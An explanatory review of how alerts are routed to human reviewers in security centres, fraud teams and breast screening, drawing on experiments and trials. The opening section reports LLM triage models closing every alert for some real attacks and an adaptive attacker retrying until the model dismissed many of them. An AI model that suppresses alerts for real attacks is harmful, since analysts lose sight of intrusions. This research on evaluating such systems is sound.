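*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counted attacks as well as alerts in a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Two of Google's Gemini models reviewed each alert in 0.9 to 6.1 seconds for less than a cent. They cut false alarms from 33 a day to about 3. But the detection software had found 39 attacks, and one model closed every alert for 12 of them and the other for 17, so analysts would never have seen those attacks.

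Canale had better results after improving the detection stage and limiting which alerts the model could close. The highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it was very confident. Over three simulated periods, this cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any detected attack. The model did close 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but another alert from each of those attacks reached a person. In three further periods, the model lost four attacks.

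The share of alerts sent to people also doesn't measure how long each one takes to review. In *LEGION* (2026), Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, who work for a security company, had agents investigate attacks in simulated companies and report suspicious addresses and domains. The agents found 82 to 88% of the addresses and domains that belonged to the attack, but 28 to 39% of what they reported did not belong to it, so an analyst still has to check each report.

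### Test networks and known attacks

Most of these recordings come from networks with simulated users, whose habits are simpler than real employees'. The combined ranking in Uetz and colleagues' study did as well on a live company network as on any other, which is some reassurance. Canale's pipelines did much worse on a real log, 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. They found the activity of a team of hired attackers only once within the allowed number of false alarms.

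Real alerts are also more common in the recordings than in most SOCs. They make up from about 0.5% to 98% of the alerts in Uetz and colleagues' datasets. The researchers left out one recording in which only two of 130,000 alerts were real, because a result based on two alerts would be unstable. An analyst reviewing the top tenth of that recording would open 13,000 alerts and find at most two real ones.

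Most of the attacks are of known types. Canale wrote some attack types after tuning the detection rules, and the complete system found 17% of those attacks, compared with 88% of attacks of the earlier types. Most of this drop occurred before any alert reached the language model, and no method of ranking or reviewing alerts can detect an attack that raised no alert.

Results can change with the logs that an organisation keeps. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 370 cases under seven log-collection setups. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could have revealed.

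The attackers in most of these tests also follow a script and don't respond to the defence. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) lists this among its limitations. Uetz and colleagues expect that attackers who knew about their ranking could partly avoid it, though not easily, because a single step often triggers several rules. Canale tested a simulated attacker who could see the model's verdict and try again, up to eight times. The weaker Gemini model then dismissed 56% of the attacks it had otherwise passed on to analysts, and the stronger one dismissed 17%.

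## Controlled experiments on how reviewers perform

The tests on recorded alerts involved no analysts, and the queueing formulas assume that a reviewer is equally quick and accurate in all conditions. Experiments with people can check that assumption by changing one condition, such as the share of false alarms, and measuring how often people are right and how long they take.

### When most alarms are false

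Axelsson predicted in 2000 that a security officer would learn to ignore a detector whose alarms were nearly all false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested a milder version of this prediction at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. Its 52 volunteers played junior analysts. They came from computing mailing lists, two computer security courses and the university's IT security office.

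Every alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which an account signs in from two cities in less time than anyone could travel between them. Participants saw details such as the number of failed logins and the type of internet provider, and could consult a guide to typical travel times. After five practice alarms, each participant decided whether to escalate each of 50 more to a senior analyst. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

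One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The results exclude one participant who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| True alarms escalated, median (mean) | 83% (78%) | 86% (69%) |
| Precision of escalations, median (mean) | 80% (80%) | 33% (42%) |
| All decisions correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
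| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Time per alarm, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant. The difference in true alarms escalated was not.

The second group's lower precision comes almost entirely from its lower base rate of true alarms, not from worse judgement. A participant who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would escalate 20 true alarms and 5 false ones in the first group, a precision of 80%. In the second group, the same rates would give 5.6 true alarms and 8.6 false ones, a precision of 39%, close to the observed mean of 42%. The share of correct decisions was also almost the same in both groups.

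The second group took 40% longer, which is more informative. This may be because people spend longer checking a detector they don't trust, or simply because false alarms take longer to judge. Either way, a company that lowers its threshold may face longer reviews as well as more of them, and the staffing calculations above allow only for the greater number. Despite the difference in time, both groups reported the same average confidence, 3.84 out of 5, and rated their workload similarly.

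The experiment leaves open whether false alarms harm detection. With only seven true alarms, one miss lowers a participant's score by 14 percentage points, and 51 people are too few to rule out a real drop as large as the 9-point difference in the means.

### When attacks are rare

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) studied how well people detect malicious emails as these become rarer. Detection got worse only when about one email in a hundred was malicious. A mail filter that removes most attacks could therefore make the remaining ones harder for employees to spot. Sawyer and Hancock also consider whether someone could deliberately create this situation for an opponent's staff.

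Reviewers may perform better if their training includes more real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes a 2012 experiment in which Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on more real attacks caught more attacks in this set and raised fewer false alarms.

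Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mainly through visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They separately estimated how well people tell targets from other objects and how much evidence people want before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on ability, but it raised the evidence people wanted by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). In the standard model of such decisions, someone who catches 90% of targets with a 10% false-alarm rate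 could, by requiring more evidence, catch 70% with a 2% false-alarm rate, with no change in ability.

The effect did not differ significantly for professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). Its true size is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which may mean that some small studies with weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data.

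Feedback made the effect stronger. Participants learned after every display whether they had been right, and most of the messages confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Fraud analysts seldom get an immediate answer, so rarity probably affects them less than many of these experiments suggest. The effect disappeared without feedback in two experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people began to count more borderline items as targets. An analyst who rarely sees a real fraud might start refusing payments that are only slightly odd.

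A threshold makes fraud less rare among the cases reviewers see. At the payment company, one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent, compared with one alert in five. In random audits of released payments, only about one in 10,000 is fraudulent. The 3 ÷ n rule for audits assumes that analysts recognise every fraud they open, but they are most likely to miss fraud when it is this rare. A company could measure how often they miss it by adding known frauds to the audit sample.

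Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty members of the British public searched 1,420 displays online for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect. But the researchers did not control whose mind wandered, so something else, such as boredom, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

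### Long sessions

The idea that vigilance fades after about half an hour goes back to wartime radar operators and to tests in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in such experiments soon vanish, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A fraud alert also stays on the screen until it expires.

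Film reading is therefore a closer comparison. In *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance*, Cowley and Gale (1997) analysed a British self-assessment scheme in which radiologists read a set of test films. The share of cases correctly called back for more tests fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, a decline that Zhang and colleagues used to check their fatigue-aware software. Performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes but didn't vary significantly with the time of day.

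Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2011), in *The time course of cancer detection performance*, consider the result consistent with radiologists gradually raising their threshold for calling women back, so that they recall fewer women both with and without cancer. The radiologists may therefore not have become worse at recognising cancer. By contrast, the reviewer whom Zhang and colleagues simulated makes more random mistakes of every kind. A fraud analyst whose threshold rose during the day would release more fraudulent payments but also refuse fewer honest ones.

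Results from actual screening are more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed data from an English trial with 360 professional readers and 1.07 million women. As readers went through up to 200 women's images without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of women they called back fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers they found did not measurably fall.

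Two readers examined each woman's images, and for half of the women they went through the batch in opposite orders. Both readers called back fewer women as they went on, so easier cases later in the batch did not cause the pattern. In a less reassuring Norwegian study of 610,104 women, the rate of detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false callbacks fell by 19%.

The English readers chose their own pace and breaks. A fraud analyst working against hold windows has less freedom, so these results don't show that she could work for two hours without missing more fraud.

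### Fraud analysts with and without a score

Two experiments used working fraud analysts and real transactions from an online retailer. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three analysts accepted or rejected transactions, half of which were fraudulent. They first saw only the transaction data. The second stage added the model's risk score, and the third added an explanation of what had contributed to the score. They reviewed 200 transactions in each of the first two conditions and 300 with each of three explanation methods.

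The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score cut their decision time by about a quarter but made them much less accurate. Explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Cutting review time by a quarter, from 10 minutes to 7.5, would let the payment company handle its 2,000 daily alerts with 42 analysts instead of 56. But the score may add little at this stage, because the retailer's analysts mostly see cases in which the model is unsure.

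Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts in a more realistic setting. Only 15% of transactions were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and analysts could pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 transactions. In two added conditions, analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether any benefit came from the content of the real ones.

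They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost money:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions

Amarasinghe and colleagues weighted each missed fraud by its dollar value, so missing a $2,000 fraud counted a hundred times as much as missing a $20 one, whereas accuracy counts them equally. They also gave missed frauds and wrongly refused customers different weights. Using this measure, they found no evidence that explanations improved decisions.

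The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one removed the apparent benefit. It also included only three analysts. More transactions would make the estimates for those three more precise but reveal little about how other analysts would respond.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

The lower accuracy with a score may be a case of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this bias: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

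Experienced professionals follow wrong advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. They saw suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system, that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% and 45.5% of the time. The comparison doesn't include radiologists working without suggestions, so part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions raising accuracy.

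Wrong advice from people can also mislead reviewers. In another experiment in the same summary, by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer to match the software's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper puts automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include cases where the advice was right and so couldn't mislead anyone, which means the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The paper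 gives only descriptive statistics for these results.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. A fraud analyst will probably overrule the software less often if she must write a paragraph to do so but can accept its suggestion with one click.

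Software can avoid giving bad advice by withholding uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with hospital clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure. It reduced overall harm but increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, and a fraud analyst could make the same mistake with a missing score. One flaw in the experiment was that some participants saw the same patient first without AI advice and later with it.

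### Planted cases, breaks and other remedies

Many countries require airports to insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. The participants were students searching for letters. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 of them, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms.

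But planted cases help only with targets that resemble them. In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was of one type, they found more real targets of that type but no more of the other. Eye tracking suggests this happened because the planted targets drew people's eyes to similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the display. So a bank that plants examples of last year's frauds may not help its reviewers catch new kinds.

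Planted cases also take up review capacity. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues added one planted display for every five real ones. At the payment company, the same ratio would raise the daily work from 2,000 alerts to 2,400, but 60 analysts can review only 2,160. Fewer planted cases might still help measure how much analysts miss, even if they did little to improve attention.

Other remedies for the rarity effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased the number of false alarms.

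The evidence for compulsory breaks is weak. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, one group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes and another for up to 60, with the option of a break. Both groups found the same share of projected threats. In breast screening, readers called back more women after breaks but did not find more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers choose how long their sessions last.

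*Trusting the Tool*, a review of research, reports that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate it, since the pathology experts still gave up 38 correct initial answers. A fraud team using this approach would probably lose much of the time that the score saves, because analysts would first have to work through every case without it. The review also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the case alone.

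A study in a working SOC gives some support for grouping related alerts. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025), five junior analysts with about three months' experience thought aloud during 400 investigations and looked at related alerts in only 48% of them. The researchers then built a tool that finds related alerts and earlier occurrences of the same alert, and reminds analysts what else to check. Four other junior analysts tried it in 36 investigations. For real attacks, analysts with the tool gathered more of the relevant information in fewer steps.

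The tool follows a set order of investigation that the group had tested earlier. Following that order raised the odds of classifying an alert correctly by 167%, which would take an analyst from 60% accuracy to about 80%. The experiment with the tool was much smaller, and it doesn't separate the benefit of seeing related alerts from the benefit of having a checklist.

### From the laboratory to a shift

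The Wilmington participants worked for less than an hour and received course credit or a place in a prize draw regardless of how well they did. An analyst can lose her job over a missed fraud, or fall behind if she checks too carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that such incentives matter. Nine of the experiments it collected found automation bias, and the four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Experiments that did find the bias in such experts reported much weaker effects, and many of the others used online workers with little reason to check the advice. The radiologists who followed wrong ratings suggest that expertise is not a reliable safeguard, though they too knew that no patient depended on their answers.

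High base rates in the laboratory probably make rarity look less harmful than it is. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2 to 5% of displays, and few went below 1%. The evidence therefore matches the mix of cases in a typical fraud queue better than the mix in random audits. Even so, fraud analysts do a different task. They compare records and may phone the customer, while most participants in these experiments searched a single picture.

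Short sessions also leave little time for habits to form. Participants who see 43 false alarms in 20 minutes may still read the next one carefully. Axelsson's prediction was about people who have seen thousands of false alarms. A trader who clicks past a long list of warnings, as one did at Citigroup in 2022, may have learned to do so over years.

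## Trials of routing by risk score in breast screening

None of the fraud or security studies described so far randomly assigned cases in a working system to different ways of routing them. Researchers in Sweden have done this in breast screening, where reviewers are also scarce and positive cases are also rare. Screening programmes regularly X-ray the breasts of women without symptoms, and more than 99% of these mammograms are free of cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a growing strain as programmes invite more age groups while many regions lack radiologists. Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*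 cites German data for 2011 to 2016, when screening found only about 70% of cancers.

### One reader or two

In the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. About 90% had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

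An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 44% fewer readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the same reduction for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. The table combines the results.

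| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back but no cancer found | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, and false alarms did not rise. Precision, here the share of recalled women who had cancer, rose from 25.5% to 30.5%.

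The 44% saving is in readings, not hours, so less time would be saved if the software's marks made each reading longer. Extra callbacks also add work. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, estimates that examining one woman who is called back takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings. By that estimate, the 83 extra callbacks in MASAI took as much work as about 2,500 to 4,200 readings, compared with the 48,000 saved. Other arrangements may save less. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, conclude that replacing the second reader with software may simply move the work to the meetings where radiologists settle disagreements.

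The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening (recall, or sensitivity) was statistically significant, but it overstates the fall in missed cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap. The AI group's radiologists probably also found some cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers they found, 23 were *in situ* (had not spread into the surrounding tissue). Finding cancers that would have been caught later or never caused harm raises the share even if no fewer cancers appear between screenings. If the AI group had had the same 338 cancers found at screening but as many found between screenings as the control group (93), its share would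 have been 78.4%, more than two thirds of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%.

### Cancers found between screenings

The number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, is a better guide to what the routing missed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The Straits Times that researchers use the rate of these cancers as a substitute for breast cancer deaths, which take much longer to measure (*AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*).

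The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group's 1.76. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that the software reduces these diagnoses by 12%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description of the data.

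MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside that limit. The trial therefore gives good evidence that cutting the readings by 44% did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, but only weak evidence that AI-supported screening reduced them.

Even this modest conclusion would be hard to reach in most fraud or security systems, where nobody may ever learn whether the software was right to let a case through. A tumour that radiologists miss often grows until the woman or her doctor notices it. The follow-up in MASAI therefore covered the women the programme had sent home and took none of the radiologists' reading time. A bank can get similar information from random audits, but each audit takes an analyst's time.

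The number of interval cancers is still an imperfect measure of misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 69% of them, even in hindsight. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a smaller review of 46 cases, put that figure at 41%. Better reading can't prevent these cases. If the Swiss figure held in Sweden, perfect reading would cut interval cancers by only 31%, so a 12% reduction, if real, would be more than a third of what is possible. Some misses also go uncounted, because a slow-growing tumour that radiologists miss may not be found until the next screening, and then it doesn't count as an interval cancer.

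Follow-up is also slow. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and by the time the full results came out in January 2026, there was a newer version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figure stayed at about 45%, so more than half would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. A comparison limited to cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement without revealing that the update was no better at picking out the missed ones.

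Doctors can also look for missed cancers instead of waiting for them to appear. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom software scored as high risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". Like below-threshold testing, this approach can't reveal missed cancers in women with low scores.

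### Normal tags and warnings in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women at 12 sites. The study tested software that advised radiologists but did not change the number of readers. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal before anyone read them. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but displayed a warning only if a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious. The warning showed the location of the possible cancer, and the radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

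In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such warnings and changed their decision after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 warnings. Because the warning came after the radiologist's judgement, it could correct a miss without influencing the first reading. The radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on these cases, compared with 16 seconds on those tagged normal.

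The normal tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among about 155,000 mammograms tagged normal. In the control group, the software classified the mammograms without showing radiologists the result, and they found 25 cancers among about 107,000 classified as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, a form of automation bias, but the numbers are small and the two sets of images may have differed. The 16 cancers possibly missed are also far fewer than the 204 found after warnings.

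PRAIM's overall result is less certain than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, abandoned their original analysis plan and reweighted the data to correct for this. After the correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, compared with about 8% in the raw data. Correcting for the imbalance should make the increase larger, but more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction.

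This problem affects much of the field. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found a 22% increase in detection. Three randomised or paired trials gave a 13% increase, with a confidence interval from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase. They warn that one would expect this pattern if differences between the groups had inflated the non-randomised results.

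Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Readings would have fallen by 57%, and the increase in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. But this calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so the trial can't yet show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

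Routine use in Copenhagen suggests one reason to keep a reader for low-risk images, which is that radiologists could compare them with the woman's earlier images and the software could not. Since November 2021, a single radiologist has read each mammogram that the software scores as low risk, about two thirds of the total. Vejborg reports that radiologists found 14 cancers among 53,438 such mammograms, and that all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous screening. In February 2026, the programme was still waiting for its data on interval cancers.

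### From mammograms to payments

MASAI reduced the number of readers from two to one, whereas a payment threshold removes the only reviewer. A Spanish study is a closer comparison because it excluded low-risk mammograms from radiologists' reading altogether. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this left radiologists with about a third of the mammograms and raised cancer detection by 15%, but also raised callbacks by nearly 15%. Radiologists read every image in the usual way in parallel, so no woman depended on the software alone.

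It is also unclear how much of the gain in MASAI came from routing. Removing the second reader from 90% of the images can't by itself reveal more cancers in them, so something else must have more than made up for losing that reader. The marks on the images are the obvious candidate, and the 204 cancers found after warnings in PRAIM show that such prompts can help readers. Routing may also have helped by concentrating the cancers in the images with high scores. If the top-scoring tenth of mammograms contained 87% of the cancers found at screening, as in the Norwegian data, about one in 18 of those mammograms showed a cancer, compared with one in 157 overall. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common. To separate the two effects, researchers would need one group with routing but no marks and another with marks but no routing. A bank that copied only the routing might save as much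 work without catching more fraud.

People reviewing mammograms also have more time than people reviewing flagged payments, which may expire in half an hour. In Germany, the screening process for a woman without cancer typically takes up to two weeks, so a mammogram that arrives during a busy afternoon can wait until the next day. MASAI therefore doesn't test what happens when cases arrive faster than people can review them.

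Unlike tumours, fraudsters can adapt to a threshold, so the results of a routing trial in a bank might hold only until they learned the new rule.

The payment company could apply the trial's design more easily than its results. It could randomly assign customers to two thresholds and compare the fraud they later report. The company misses about 100 frauds a day, so within two days it would have more missed cases than the 175 interval cancers in all of MASAI. It would have to wait, though, for customers to notice and report them. Criminals who discovered which customers had the looser threshold might target them, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The design would be of little use for money laundering, because customers rarely report it.

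## Records and surveys from security operations centres

Few SOCs let outsiders study their logs, which contain sensitive details of their defences. Much of the evidence about working SOCs therefore comes from security companies describing their own products, or from surveys those companies paid for. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which gave researchers four years of alerts and its own reports on successful attacks.

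### One centre's alerts

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted 115.6 million alerts from the centre's network monitoring between April 2018 and July 2022. The SOC had nine members and protected thousands of servers with more than 17,000 users. Until August 2020 it received about 134,700 alerts a day. From December 2020, after the centre had improved its detection rules, the average was about 25,000. Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts from this later period by cause:

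| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Known harmless causes | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Software dealt with 45% of these alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address that caused them. That left about 13,800 a day. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about 380 analysts, so the SOC must have handled most of them in bulk or not at all.

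The 0.01% figure is a poor guide to other SOCs because it depends on how many alerts a few intruders triggered. Only three successful attacks occurred in this period, and one of them caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without that attack, the share would have been about one alert in 1.1 million. The figure is also a minimum, since the unknown alerts may include attacks that nobody noticed.

Over the full four years, the centre recorded 11 successful attacks, and its network alerts failed to reveal four of them. Account owners noticed two of the four, and other people or tools found the rest. In all four, the intruder used somebody's account and did things that looked mostly normal on the network, such as stealing a few files or sending some phishing emails. Even by reviewing every network alert perfectly, the centre would have found at most seven of the 11 attacks. It also had other tools,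 such as monitoring on individual computers, whose alerts the researchers couldn't study.

### What "false positive" can mean

Precision depends on which alerts count as correct. At the NCSA, precision was 0.01% counting only successful attacks and at least 27% counting failed ones too. A failed attack is malicious, but it usually needs no action from an analyst.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) found similar confusion in interviews with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate for their own SOC. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one said that one in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

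The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant to security happened, from "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched activity that the organisation had a legitimate reason for. For instance, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that still depend on them. One SOC had a customer that sold furniture called drop tables. Every sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because it also catches real attacks.

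More accurate detection software would do little about the Java alerts, because those alerts are already accurate. Reducing them takes knowledge of the organisation, which analysts often lack. In one SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic before they learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them. One engineer said that most analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks are afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, so they report many harmless ones.

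Yang and colleagues use the term "benign trigger" more loosely. More than a third of the alerts in their harmless group were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something. A slightly larger share came from outside companies that the centre had hired to test its defences. A simple filter can remove most alerts of both kinds, so the 49% doesn't mean that analysts had to make seven million separate judgements.

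### From alert to response

At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an intruder found an NCSA database server that had a user account with no password. By 03:44 the intruder had downloaded three files to the server and begun using it to scan other organisations' computers, which set off the first alert. The server caused 1,100 alerts over the next three and a half hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in four hours. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11.

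Reading the alert did not cause the delay. A ten-minute review starting at 03:44 would have been too late to stop the download, but it could have ended the scanning more than three hours earlier. The centre's software immediately blocked another part of the attack, the intruder's scans of the centre's own network, without human review.

This delay fits a wider pattern in the centre's reports, which go back to 2002. Attacks began about equally often on every day of the week, but the SOC discovered most on Mondays and fewest on Sundays. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 am. The SOC operates around the clock but has fewer people at night. The NCSA data can't show how much a different rota would have helped, but they suggest that the timing of shifts matters in SOCs, as it did in *PixSim*'s simulated banks.

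Published figures for review time vary widely and measure different things:

- Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, give 1 to 16 minutes for the security company Sophos, leaving out the fastest and slowest 5% of alerts.
- Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SherAgent*, give 10 to 20 minutes for a serious alert at a large internet company.
- Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports an average of 75 minutes per investigation, from a survey.

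Only the Sophos figure appears to come from records. Li and colleagues took theirs from a questionnaire that ten practitioners answered. The questionnaire listed 10 to 20 minutes as an option for how much time their software saved, but the options for how long an investigation took were 1 to 10, 10 to 30 and more than 30 minutes. The ten minutes assumed for the hypothetical payment company is therefore reasonable for a first look at a security alert, but a full investigation may take much longer.

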